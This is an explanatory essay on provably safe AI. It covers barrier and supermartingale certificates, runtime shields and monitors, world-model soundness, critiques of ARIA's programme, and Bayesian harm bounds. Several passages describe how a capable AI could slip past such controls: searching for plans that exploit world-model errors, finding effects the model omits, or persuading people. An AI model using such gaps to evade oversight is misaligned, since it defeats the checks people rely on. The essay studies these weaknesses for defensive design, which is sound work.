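Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a physical machine has infinitely many states and no program can check them one by one. A barrier certificate gets around this with a function *B* that assigns a number to every state. In their general definition, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, allow the proof to look several steps ahead. In the simplest case it looks one step ahead, and there must be three numbers *γ* ≤ *δ* < *η* such that:

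- *B*(*x*) ≤ *γ* for every starting state *x*
- *B*(*x*) ≥ *η* for every unsafe state *x*
- if *B*(*x*) ≤ *δ*, then *B*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) ≤ *δ* for every possible disturbance *u*

Here *f*(*x*, *u*) is the state that follows *x*. *B* starts at or below *δ*, and no step can raise it above *δ*, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a tank holds *B* liters of water. Every minute it loses a tenth of its water, while a faulty pump adds between 0 and 1 liter. The tank starts with at most *γ* = 8 liters and overflows at *η* = 12. If it holds at most *δ* = 10 liters now, it will hold at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 a minute later. Because it starts below 10 liters, it will never overflow, however much the pump adds within that range.

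For a complicated machine, people usually can't guess a suitable *B*, so researchers train a neural network to serve as *B* and have a verifier check the inequalities. They usually alternate between training and checking until a network passes. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines the two steps by training on whole regions of states instead of sample points. When the training error reaches zero, the certificate is valid without a separate check.

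Systems become harder to verify as they gain variables. If a verifier divides the range of each variable into ten parts, it must check 100 regions for two variables and 10²⁰ for 20. In a comparison in *SCORE* (2026), methods that pair neural networks with exact logical solvers timed out on systems with more than two variables. SCORE's own method handled 500 variables, but it provides statistical evidence instead of a proof.

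Alavi and colleagues certified much larger systems, including a simulated traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. Their method works only on monotone systems, in which having more of something now never leads to less later. The water tank is monotone, so checking the fullest allowed tank with the highest inflow covers every other case. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs the method needs grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The certificates are formally valid, but the method also requires that the unsafe states be those above some limit, such as too many cars on a road.

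The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to how hard a system is to certify. Each simulated F-16 had only 16 variables, but aircraft aren't monotone. Raising the nose makes an aircraft climb, but raising it too far makes it stall and fall. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The resulting bounds can be loose, however, so a verifier may fail to certify a safe system.

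If the disturbances are random, an absolute guarantee may be impossible. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this case called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It bounds the probability that a machine reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. The certificate is a function *V* that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least *β* in every unsafe state. In any state *x* outside the goal where *V*(*x*) is still below *β*, it must also satisfy:

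E[*V*(next state)] ≤ *V*(*x*) − *ε*

Here E is the average over the random disturbances and *ε* is a small positive number. Since *V* starts at 1 or less and falls on average, its average can't rise above 1. If *V* had more than a 1/*β* chance of reaching *β*, its average would exceed 1, so the chance of entering an unsafe state is at most 1/*β*. *V* also can't fall forever without becoming negative, so the machine must eventually reach either its goal or the level *β*. It therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/*β*, the bound given in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026). With *β* = 100 this is 99%. Limiting the risk to 1 in 10,000, as in Dalrymple's plan, requires *β* = 10,000.

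Mathematically, the bounds can be arbitrarily strict, but researchers have mostly applied them to small systems. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three reinforcement learning tasks. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the idea to continuous time and illustrates it with a neural network that balances a pendulum upside down.

### Changing the controller

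A supermartingale certificate covers only one controller. The average in its inequality depends on what the controller does, so developers need a new proof if they retrain the controller or replace it with a more capable one. *VeRecycle* (2025) offers a way to reuse these certificates after the machine's behavior changes, but a new controller can change behavior in every state.

A barrier certificate can avoid this problem. In its last inequality, *u* can stand for the AI's commands instead of outside disturbances. If the inequality holds for every command the AI can give, the certificate covers every possible controller, including future ones. Few machines are safe under every command, so in practice a shield has to block the dangerous commands first.

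Black-box simplex has the same advantage, since its safety theorem holds for any outputs from the two controllers. Mehmood and colleagues tested it with controllers they had deliberately weakened by cutting their calculations short. In one run with 12 simulated robots, the decision module rejected the proposed commands ten times, and all the robots reached their targets without colliding. These tests show that the design tolerates weakened controllers, but a sharp left turn would involve a controller much more capable than its designers expected.

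The closest thing to a test of that comes from software. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) studies AI agents that act by calling tools, for example to delete a file. Developers replace the language models in such agents every few months, so Baheri and Wei wanted a certificate that would stay valid when the model changed.

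In their design, engineers describe the agent's situation with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected folder. A shield lists the actions the agent may take in each situation, always including one that stops and hands control to a human. Logs of earlier runs show how often each action led to each new situation, and the method adds a margin of error to these frequencies. It then works backward from the end of the task to bound the risk:

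*R*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted actions *a* and plausible probabilities *q* of Σ *q*(*s*′) *R*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

*R*ₖ(*s*) bounds the chance of irreversible harm within *k* steps of situation *s*. The sum runs over the situations *s*′ that could come next. The bound applies even to an agent that is trying to do harm, because the formula uses the worst permitted action at every step.

Baheri and Wei built a shield from the logs of a simple scripted agent and then used it to constrain language models. They recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes in a test file system, across seven controllers, six of which were based on openly available models. The shield also worked against a hazard that had never appeared in the logs. A simpler method, which assumed the logged frequencies were accurate, certified the system as safe and then failed.

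On their own, 1,050 clean episodes show with 95% confidence only that the rate of harm in such episodes is below about 0.3%. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee, but only if the engineers have listed every fact that affects what happens next and anticipated every result of each action. A more capable model might find a command with a result they overlooked. The theorem also assumes that the environment responds in the same way to every agent, which excludes environments containing people whom a more persuasive model could talk into something.

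Shrinking the margin of error also takes a lot of data. Suppose the shield covers 50 combinations of situation and action, and one of those actions might cause harm but has been harmless in all 1,000 logged uses. At 95% confidence, Baheri and Wei's formula can only limit the risk to about 6% per use. Lowering that to 1 in 10,000 would take about 380 million harmless uses. Statistical methods designed for rare events could reduce that to about 70,000, but nobody should run even that many trials of an action that might cause a catastrophe. Engineers need to rule out harm by understanding how the tool works, or else forbid the action.

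### ARIA's projects and a bet about a lock

ARIA wrote that the success of the program Dalrymple founded would depend on showing that a gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain. Its call for proposals listed energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare as possible areas. The result ARIA has described in most detail comes from HASH, a start-up working on supply chains for medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses for the approach. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA reports no safety guarantee for a working supply chain.

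Further demonstrations on physical systems may take a while. When the program Dalrymple started shifted toward cybersecurity, ARIA let the existing application projects finish but canceled the call for a second phase. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, still lists certified combinations of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as a later goal.

In early 2025, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic engineer who had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the approach "vaporware" in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He said he would love to see a demonstration project but did not find detailed papers compelling. Another commenter replied that this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old, no researcher the commenter knew of had promised major projects for 2024, and projects funded by ARIA and others would serve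 as tests.

That reply was reasonable at the time, but it is weaker now that ARIA has dropped the second phase of its physical applications. The charge is too broad if it covers the whole method, since engineers were using simplex designs long before anyone spoke of guaranteed-safe AI. It is a fairer criticism of the claim that AI will extend such guarantees to systems that nobody can yet model well.

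Runtime monitors are useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on a world model and monitors are meant to catch errors in that model. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's further argument that monitors are an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot played well enough to beat most people, but nobody has proved how large the error in the approximation can be. A monitor could detect when the real ball departs from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

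Hatfield-Dodds had already bet money on his doubts. In 2024, Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro listed projects that could advance the approach Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed, including a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber bet $1,000 against his $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking and built at least three locks that match it. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lockpickers can study it in advance. Goldhaber wins if such locks exist and experts have made credible attempts to pick one by the end of 2027 and failed. If the locks exist but nobody makes a credible attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity.

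Goldhaber did not concede, but he later put his chance of winning below 10% because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The first deadline is the end of December 2026. If he loses because nobody built the lock, the bet will show that the idea attracted little effort, but not whether such a lock is possible.

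## Can a model of the world be accurate enough to support a guarantee?

Building the lock in Goldhaber's bet requires a world model of metal parts, springs and picks. Engineers know roughly how to write one, since a lock has few parts and its designer chooses all of them. But many harms people fear from powerful AI would involve things nobody designed, such as living cells, economies and human minds. Critics doubt that anyone can model these well enough to prove something useful about them.

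### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if developers succeeded in building it:

- Level 0: There is no explicit model. The training data and the code contain assumptions about the world that nobody has written down.
- Level 1: A trained simulator predicts what will happen, but nobody can read how it does so.
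- Level 2: A machine-learning system generates many candidate causal models, which state what affects what and how probably. People can test the system by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published.
- Level 3: Human experts have fully audited the causal models, which AI may have helped to write.
- Level 4: A formal proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
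- Level 5: The proof needs no model, because it shows that the specification holds in every possible world.

Level 5 suits purely mathematical claims about a program's inputs and outputs, so claims about harm need a lower level. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models will always work for systems that affect users, ecosystems or the world economy. AI may have to learn those models instead. A system can mix levels, with a strong model of its own hardware and a weaker one of the people around it.

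The sound abstraction at level 4 has an exact meaning. Suppose the model describes real states coarsely, for example as "the line carries between 90 and 100 megawatts". Leaving probability aside, the abstraction is sound if:

whenever a real state *x* can become *x*′, and *a* describes *x*, the model allows *a* to become some *a*′ that describes *x*′

By induction, the model then has a description for every state the world can reach. If no description reachable in the model includes an unsafe state, the world cannot reach an unsafe state. This holds however vague the descriptions are, provided they are true.

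Dalrymple and colleagues consider current physics good enough to start from, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would have to keep the system within the conditions where the theories are known to hold. The main obstacle is computation. Nobody can calculate the behavior of a power plant from its elementary particles, so the proof would have to proceed in stages, from particles to atoms to molecules to fluids. Scientists often use such chains of approximations, but they usually trust each one because it agrees with experiments, even though no one has proven a limit on its error.

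### The Mars lander

In 2024 Andrew Dickson wrote one of the most detailed critiques of the approach. His basic objection is that proofs are about symbols and never about the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the physical process of landing or hardware faults such as a defective transistor, which could still have stopped the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

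*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which describes a textbook on proofs about computer-controlled machines, warns that a safety proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model is adequate.

Ammann accepts it too, but she replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be inexact and still be correct. A model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Modelers can represent what they don't know with probabilities, or with nondeterminism, which means listing the possibilities without saying how likely they are. The toy power grid's model did the latter by allowing any demand from 140 to 160 megawatts. A plan then has to be safe in every listed case. Dalrymple and colleagues would model each person this way, as a set of possible behaviors.

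It is easy to make a model sound by allowing more possibilities. If the toy grid's model allowed any level of demand, it would certainly include the true one, but no plan would pass because the town can never get more than 180 megawatts. It is hard to find a model broad enough to include the real world and narrow enough for a useful plan to pass. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that this is feasible "risible".

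For some machines it is feasible, at least approximately. Engineers usually fit a model to measurements by making its average error small. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, point out that this puts no limit on how far the real machine can depart from the model. Their method keeps the fitted model, adds a range of possible disturbances, and finds the smallest range that accounts for every measured run. In the simplest version, the aim is that for every time step *k* and every test case:

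*Y*ₖ(machine) ⊆ *Y*ₖ(model)

Here *Y*ₖ is the set of outputs possible at step *k*. If this condition holds and the model cannot reach an unsafe output, the machine cannot reach one either.

But engineers can measure only a finite number of runs. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), an earlier paper on such models, acknowledges that engineers can check the condition on their samples but cannot prove it in general. Lützow and colleagues therefore bound the probability that a new run falls outside the model. The bound assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the measured ones. That assumption may fail if an AI chooses the inputs to suit its plan.

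The method is still useful for ordinary engineering. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a car's brake system on a test bench, including a hydraulic unit treated as a black box. The paper also proves that the property still holds when engineers connect parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. If a machine has ten parts and each comes in three versions, engineers can analyze 30 part versions separately instead of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete machines.

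### Viruses and cell membranes

Dickson doubts that anything similar will work for the threats that matter most. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove that a DNA synthesizer can't make a dangerous virus. Dickson says that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating it inside an entire human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

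Ammann answers by narrowing the question to whether a virus can enter a human cell, which it must do to infect someone. One could model how each protein the virus makes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometers in radius. If no viral protein can help the virus enter, it cannot infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts as a consequence of overapproximation.

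This sensibly simplifies the problem, because it replaces a prediction about a whole body with a check on a condition that infection requires. But the check is sound only if it covers every way a virus can enter a cell, and checking proteins pair by pair doesn't. HIV attaches to one human protein, changes shape, and then uses a second human protein to enter. Checking whether either protein alone would let the virus in could miss this. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that contained only proteins could miss them too.

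Developers could fix both problems, but with drawbacks. They could reject any virus that binds to a human cell, which would rule out additional useful products. Or they could model human proteins two at a time, which would greatly increase the number of combinations to check. If a virus makes 10 proteins and human cells carry 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, the number rises from 30,000 to about 45 million. But developers can only add the routes they know about, and a proof about the listed routes doesn't show whether any are missing.

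The check also covers only part of what people would want from a safe synthesizer. Dalrymple and colleagues use DNA screening as an example, and their specification also rejects sequences that could help someone make toxic chemicals. A gene for a bacterial toxin can harm people even if no virus enters a cell. A virus that cannot infect humans might destroy crops, or mutate until it can infect humans.

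Ammann presents the check as the start of a larger defense. Laboratories would develop antibodies against every protein the check flagged, and synthesizers would not make a flagged protein unless an antibody could neutralize it. She says this is too hard for now.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro writes that he and Tegmark never meant the synthesizer to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board, for example, could keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes only those. This is much easier to prove, because a program can check exactly whether a sequence is on a list. But the board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and it will have the least evidence about new molecules, which are what people would most want a very capable AI to design.

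### Missing measurements

Even with perfect equations, a prediction requires data on the system's starting state, and Dickson argues that nobody can measure that state in enough detail. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a brain fragment about one-millionth the size of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

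Ammann replies that only a deterministic model needs complete data. The proof about the toy grid used only the range of demand, not the actual demand. The proof that the leaky water tank never overflows required only that the tank start with at most 8 liters.

This works as long as small uncertainties stay small. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially. If an uncertainty of one millimeter doubles at every step, it exceeds a kilometer after 20 steps, and a sound model then has to allow almost any outcome. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaos. Dickson predicted that any guarantees would cover only short periods, and for many systems that is probably right. Ammann thinks short guarantees can still be very useful, because the AI may only need to stay where a backup controller can take over for the next step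 or two.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious answer to complexity. Many of the worst scenarios assume that an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, and they argue that a world predictable enough for that is also predictable enough for people to model. But the AI only needs to predict the results of the plan it has chosen, and it can correct course along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan that might pass verification. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read.

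A stronger argument for provable safety is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world. Training and testing an AI also rely on the future resembling the past in certain ways. A world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, so people can examine them.

### The machine in the proof

Dickson also objects that the actual machine may differ from the one in the proof, for example because of a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that proofs would have to come with continuous physical inspections, including access to source code and hardware designs, and that AI companies are unlikely to agree to this.

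The cryptography Ammann proposes can't show that the chip runs the program as the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a formally verified boundary around AI agents, but its theorem still excludes hardware faults, flaws in the operating system's kernel, and leaks through timing and other side channels.

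This problem looks more manageable than the one about viruses, because people build the machine and can change it. Omohundro argues more generally in his comment that engineers don't have to model the world as they find it. They can design systems to be predictable, as chip designers do by following rules that limit what they may draw. In the toy grid, the operators could install a device that disconnects the line before its load exceeds 100 megawatts. The town might lose power, but the operators could use the model to show that the line is safe without relying on a forecast.

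### Noticing that the model is wrong

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) acknowledges that any model will differ somewhat from the real system. Its robots therefore use ModelPlex, which derives a runtime monitor from a verified model by automatic proof. The monitor checks whether the change between successive measurements is consistent with the model.

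For example, the leaky water tank loses a tenth of its water and gains at most 1 liter each minute, so if it holds 8 liters now, it should hold between 7.2 and 8.2 liters a minute later. A reading of 8.5 means that the model or the sensor is wrong. The tank doesn't overflow until it holds 12 liters, so the operators have time to turn off the pump.

When such an alarm goes off, an explicit model makes the mistake easier to find. The system in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) explores small puzzle worlds, writes down the rules it infers, and proves theorems about them in Lean. Lean has already checked the reasoning, so if a proven prediction fails, one of the written rules must be wrong.

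An alarm helps only if the harm can still be prevented or undone. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that switching to a fallback repairs the situation if the action that caused the alarm had no permanent physical effect. An operator can cancel a bad command before it reaches a power plant but can't recall a virus that has started to spread. Learned monitors have a similar weakness. *When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a safety filter that adjusts to errors in a robot's world model, but acknowledges that the filter only reacts to these errors and gives no formal guarantee.

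### A thousand steps

A model that is slightly wrong may still support a useful guarantee if people know how often it is wrong. If it is right at each step with probability at least 1 − *ε*, multiplying over *n* steps gives the lower bound that Dalrymple and colleagues put on the chance that a provably safe plan stays safe in reality:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

For a plan of 1,000 steps, a model that is right 99.9% of the time (*ε* = 0.001) has about a 0.37 probability of being right at every step, which can't support much of a guarantee. With an *ε* of 0.000001, that probability rises to about 0.999.

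When the total risk is small, it is roughly *nε*. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year. Keeping the year's risk below 1% requires an *ε* of about 3 in 10 billion. To establish that with 95% confidence by observation alone, engineers would have to watch the system for about 300 years without seeing an error.

The formula gives a lower bound on the probability of safety, and the real risk may be much smaller because most errors in a model do no harm. But people can claim the smaller figure only if they know which errors are harmless. Dividing a long plan into short ones helps if people or monitors correct the model between them. Without those corrections, a thousand proofs about one step each leave the same total risk as one proof about a thousand steps.

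### What search does to an estimate

The formula treats *ε* as a fixed property of the model, but a stronger search for plans can raise it. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 exploits an error, meaning that it is safe in the model and dangerous in reality. Someone who picks a plan at random runs a risk of 0.01%. An AI that searches 100,000 independent plans comes across at least one of the dangerous ones with probability:

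1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

On average it will find ten. It may not choose any of them, but it is more likely to choose one if the model's error makes that one look better. The verifier won't catch the error, because it uses the same model.

Researchers have measured this effect in learned simulators, which correspond to level 1. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a standard planner that tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will do best, and then tries new ones similar to those. On a task that involved moving through a door between two rooms, the plans worked 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the model kept predicting better results.

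In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The model's predictions were almost useless for telling bad plans from good ones. Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped on the door task, but not on one where a robot arm moved a cube. Adding a check on whether the planned actions matched the predicted movements raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%, so better methods can partly fix the problem. The planners found the model's errors by searching for plans that scored well, without any intent to deceive.

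*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It considers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true. Apart from trivial cases, any model whose ranking of a large enough set of policies differs from the true ranking will get at least one pair backward. This is true even among policies that are nearly the best possible.

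A reversed pair may cost very little, so the paper also limits how large the mistake can be. Let *δ* be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, and let *H* be roughly the number of steps the planner looks ahead. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the model and reality cannot both favor opposite policies by more than about:

*H*²*δ*

When *δ* is 0.0001, this is 0.01 for ten steps and 1 for a hundred. Planning ten times as far ahead allows mistakes a hundred times as large, so good average predictions are weak evidence of safety. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) also finds that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety.

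### Why a sound model is different

A sound overapproximation does not have this problem. For any plan, let *R* be the set of outcomes it could have in reality, *M* the set it could have in the model, and *S* the set of safe outcomes. Soundness means that *R* ⊆ *M* for every plan. If the verifier confirms that *M* ⊆ *S*, then *R* ⊆ *S*. This holds for every plan that passes the check, so searching through more plans can't turn up an exception. With an estimated model, *R* ⊆ *M* holds only for most plans, and a search can find the others.

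In the toy grid, a model that used the line's typical capacity of 100 megawatts would be nearly always right, but the cheapest plan would overload the line in hot weather. A sound model might instead use a lower bound of 95 megawatts, which the line can carry in any weather. The town would have to buy a little more expensive local power, but no plan that passed the check could overload the line.

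People can never be certain that a model is sound. But if they are 99% sure, a plan that passes is safe with probability at least 99%, however many plans the AI tried. In the other 1% of cases, the model has a flaw, and a strong search will probably find it. The assurance from an estimated model's error rate, by contrast, keeps shrinking as the search gets stronger.

The argument for provable safety therefore depends on people's reasons for believing that a model is sound. Measured runs are weak evidence of soundness when an AI can look for situations nobody measured. Physical laws and deliberate design give better reasons, because they explain why an exception cannot occur. Engineers can often give such reasons for power lines and brakes, but biologists mostly can't rule out undiscovered routes by which a virus might enter a cell.

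Human behavior is even harder to model. A town's demand for electricity is predictable partly because thousands of people decide separately when to turn on their kettles, and their choices average out. Ammann excludes problems that depend on individual behavior that doesn't average out. But an AI that could persuade many people to act at once would undermine the averaging. People also change their behavior without being persuaded. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make earlier safety estimates unreliable.

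A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than *N* bits can manipulate a person, and keeping the AI's messages below that length. That would be simple to check, but the commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*.

### The range of capability

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits its claims for the approach to AIs within a range of capabilities. The range starts with systems that may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, because they could exploit human psychology, copy themselves onto other computers, or do research and improve themselves without help. It ends at systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Past that point, the AI would know of ways to affect the world that no human-made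 model contains.

The upper limit is a substantial concession. Soares asked which safety properties would survive a jump in capabilities, and Ammann's answer is that this one would survive only a limited jump. People would also have to know when an AI was approaching the limit. If capabilities rise suddenly, an AI could pass through the whole range before anyone had built a gatekeeper suited to it.

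A guarantee may also fail without the AI discovering any new physics. The AI only needs to find something relevant that the world model omits. This could be familiar physics, such as the way that repeatedly using one row of a memory chip can disturb the rows next to it, or a route into cells that biologists have overlooked. Finding such an omission might require an extraordinary discovery in a well-designed machine, but a good researcher might be able to do it in biology.

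Defenders of the approach reply that the world model has to cover only the quantities in the specification, for the outputs the AI is allowed to produce, and doesn't have to predict as well as the AI. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without predicting when the earthquake will come. The model can also be much simpler than the best plans made within it, just as the rules of Go are much simpler than the best strategies for playing it.

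This is convincing when few things can affect the quantity in question, but less so when almost anything can. Suppose an AI writes a program that sends ordinary requests to databases across the internet. People may be able to prove exactly which requests it will send. But if a request triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, predicting the harm requires a model of that database and of every other system the program might reach.

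A sound model doesn't need to contain everything the AI knows, because worst-case assumptions can cover whatever it leaves out. But when the model is too vague to confirm that a good plan is safe, the AI's extra knowledge is wasted. One commenter asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only where they could verify its answers. The share is probably large for power grids and small for medicine, where several models often fit the evidence and checking plans against all of them might rule out almost everything.

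## What can be guaranteed when nobody knows which world model is right?

When several models fit the evidence, developers can keep them all, weight each by how well it has predicted the data so far, and block any action that is dangerous according to a plausible enough model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove limits on how much risk such a check can let through. Their oracle estimates the probability of harm, while a separate AI takes the actions.

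In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the world model is a weighted collection of theories that each assign probabilities to everything the system might observe. The specification is a yes-or-no variable for harm. For each proposed action, the verifier compares a bound on the probability of harm with an acceptable level.

### Weighing three theories

Before seeing any data, people give each theory *τ* a prior weight P(*τ*). After they observe data *D*, Bayes' rule gives its posterior weight:

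P(*τ* | *D*) ∝ P(*τ*) × P(*D* | *τ*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each result by the sum of all the results makes the weights add up to 1. A theory gains weight if it assigned the observed data a higher probability than its rivals did.

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes to heat a reactor ten degrees above its usual temperature. Engineers have three theories of how the reactor would respond, and they started by giving each a weight of 1/3. The plant's records turned out to be 10 times as likely under the stable theory as under the leak theory, and 90 times as likely as under the runaway theory. This gives:

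| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Leak | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Runaway | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The usual Bayesian estimate of the risk is the weighted average, 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.6 ≈ 0.009, which is far too low if the runaway theory is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The others can outvote that member, but the highest risk any member predicts can't be lower than the true risk.

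The worst case is 0.02 if the engineers ignore theories with a weight below 0.05, and 0.6 if they ignore none. If they accept a risk of up to 1%, they would heat the reactor based on the average, but not on either worst case. If they accept up to 5% and use the worst case, they would heat it only if they ignored the runaway theory. The stable theory is probably true, and if it is, refusing means giving up a harmless improvement. Such needless refusals become more common as people add theories, because with enough of them, at least one will predict disaster from almost any action.

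### The bound for independent data

The simplest theorem applies when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If a countable set of theories, all making different predictions, includes the true theory *τ*\* with a prior weight above zero, then the posterior weight of *τ*\* approaches 1 with probability 1.

The bound on harm uses a single cautious theory *τ̃*, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. With probability 1, there is some number *N* such that after *N* or more observations:

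P(harm | *x*, *τ*\*, *D*) ≤ P(harm | *x*, *τ̃*, *D*)

Here *x* is the situation together with the proposed action. Let *w*\* and *h*\* be the true theory's weight and predicted harm, and *w̃* and *h̃* the cautious theory's. With enough data the true theory has the largest weight, so *w*\**h̃* ≥ *w̃h̃*. We also have *w̃h̃* ≥ *w*\**h*\* by the choice of *τ̃*. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by *w*\* gives *h̃* ≥ *h*\*.

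For the reactor, the products are 0.0009 for the stable theory, 0.0018 for the leak theory and 0.006 for the runaway theory, so the rule selects the runaway theory, which gives a bound of 0.6.

The theorem doesn't give a value for *N*, so the engineers can't tell whether they have enough data. If the runaway theory had predicted a risk of 0.1 instead of 0.6, its product would have been 0.001. The rule would then have selected the leak theory and a bound of 0.02, which is too low if the runaway theory is true. Theories that disagree only about rare events also take a long time to tell apart, because most observations provide almost no evidence about which is right.

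### The bounds for dependent data

An AI's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues therefore also prove results for theories that describe a whole sequence of observations. The true theory may never dominate, but its posterior weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight. For any *δ* above 0, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the posterior weight never falls below *δ* times the prior weight.

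The proof resembles the one for the supermartingale certificates that bound a machine's chance of failure. Let *W* be 1 divided by the true theory's current weight. When an observation *z* arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies *W* by *m*(*z*)/*p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability the true theory gave to *z* and *m*(*z*) is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories gave to *z*. Since *z* occurs with probability *p*(*z*), the average of the new *W* is at most *W* × Σ *m*(*z*) = *W*. Because *W* is positive and never rises on average, it has at most a *δ* chance of ever reaching 1/*δ* times its starting value of 1/prior.

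This leads to a weak bound on harm. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, at every time and for every action:

P(harm | *τ*\*) ≤ max over theories of (weight × predicted harm) / (*δ* × prior weight of *τ*\*)

For the reactor at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.006 / (0.05 × 1/3) = 0.36. If the prior weight in the denominator is small, the bound can exceed 1, which makes it useless to the engineers.

A stronger bound comes from discarding implausible theories. Rank the theories by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of itself and every theory above it. If *α* is less than *δ* times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, at every time and for every action:

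P(harm | *τ*\*) ≤ max over kept theories of predicted harm

With *α* = 0.05, the engineers keep the stable and leak theories and get a bound of 0.02. Because each theory had a prior probability of 1/3, the theorem guarantees this bound with just under 85% confidence. Lowering *α* to 0.016 raises the confidence to 95% and still excludes the runaway theory, so the bound stays at 0.02. For 99% confidence, *α* must be below about 0.0033, which brings the runaway theory back and raises the bound 30-fold, to 0.6.

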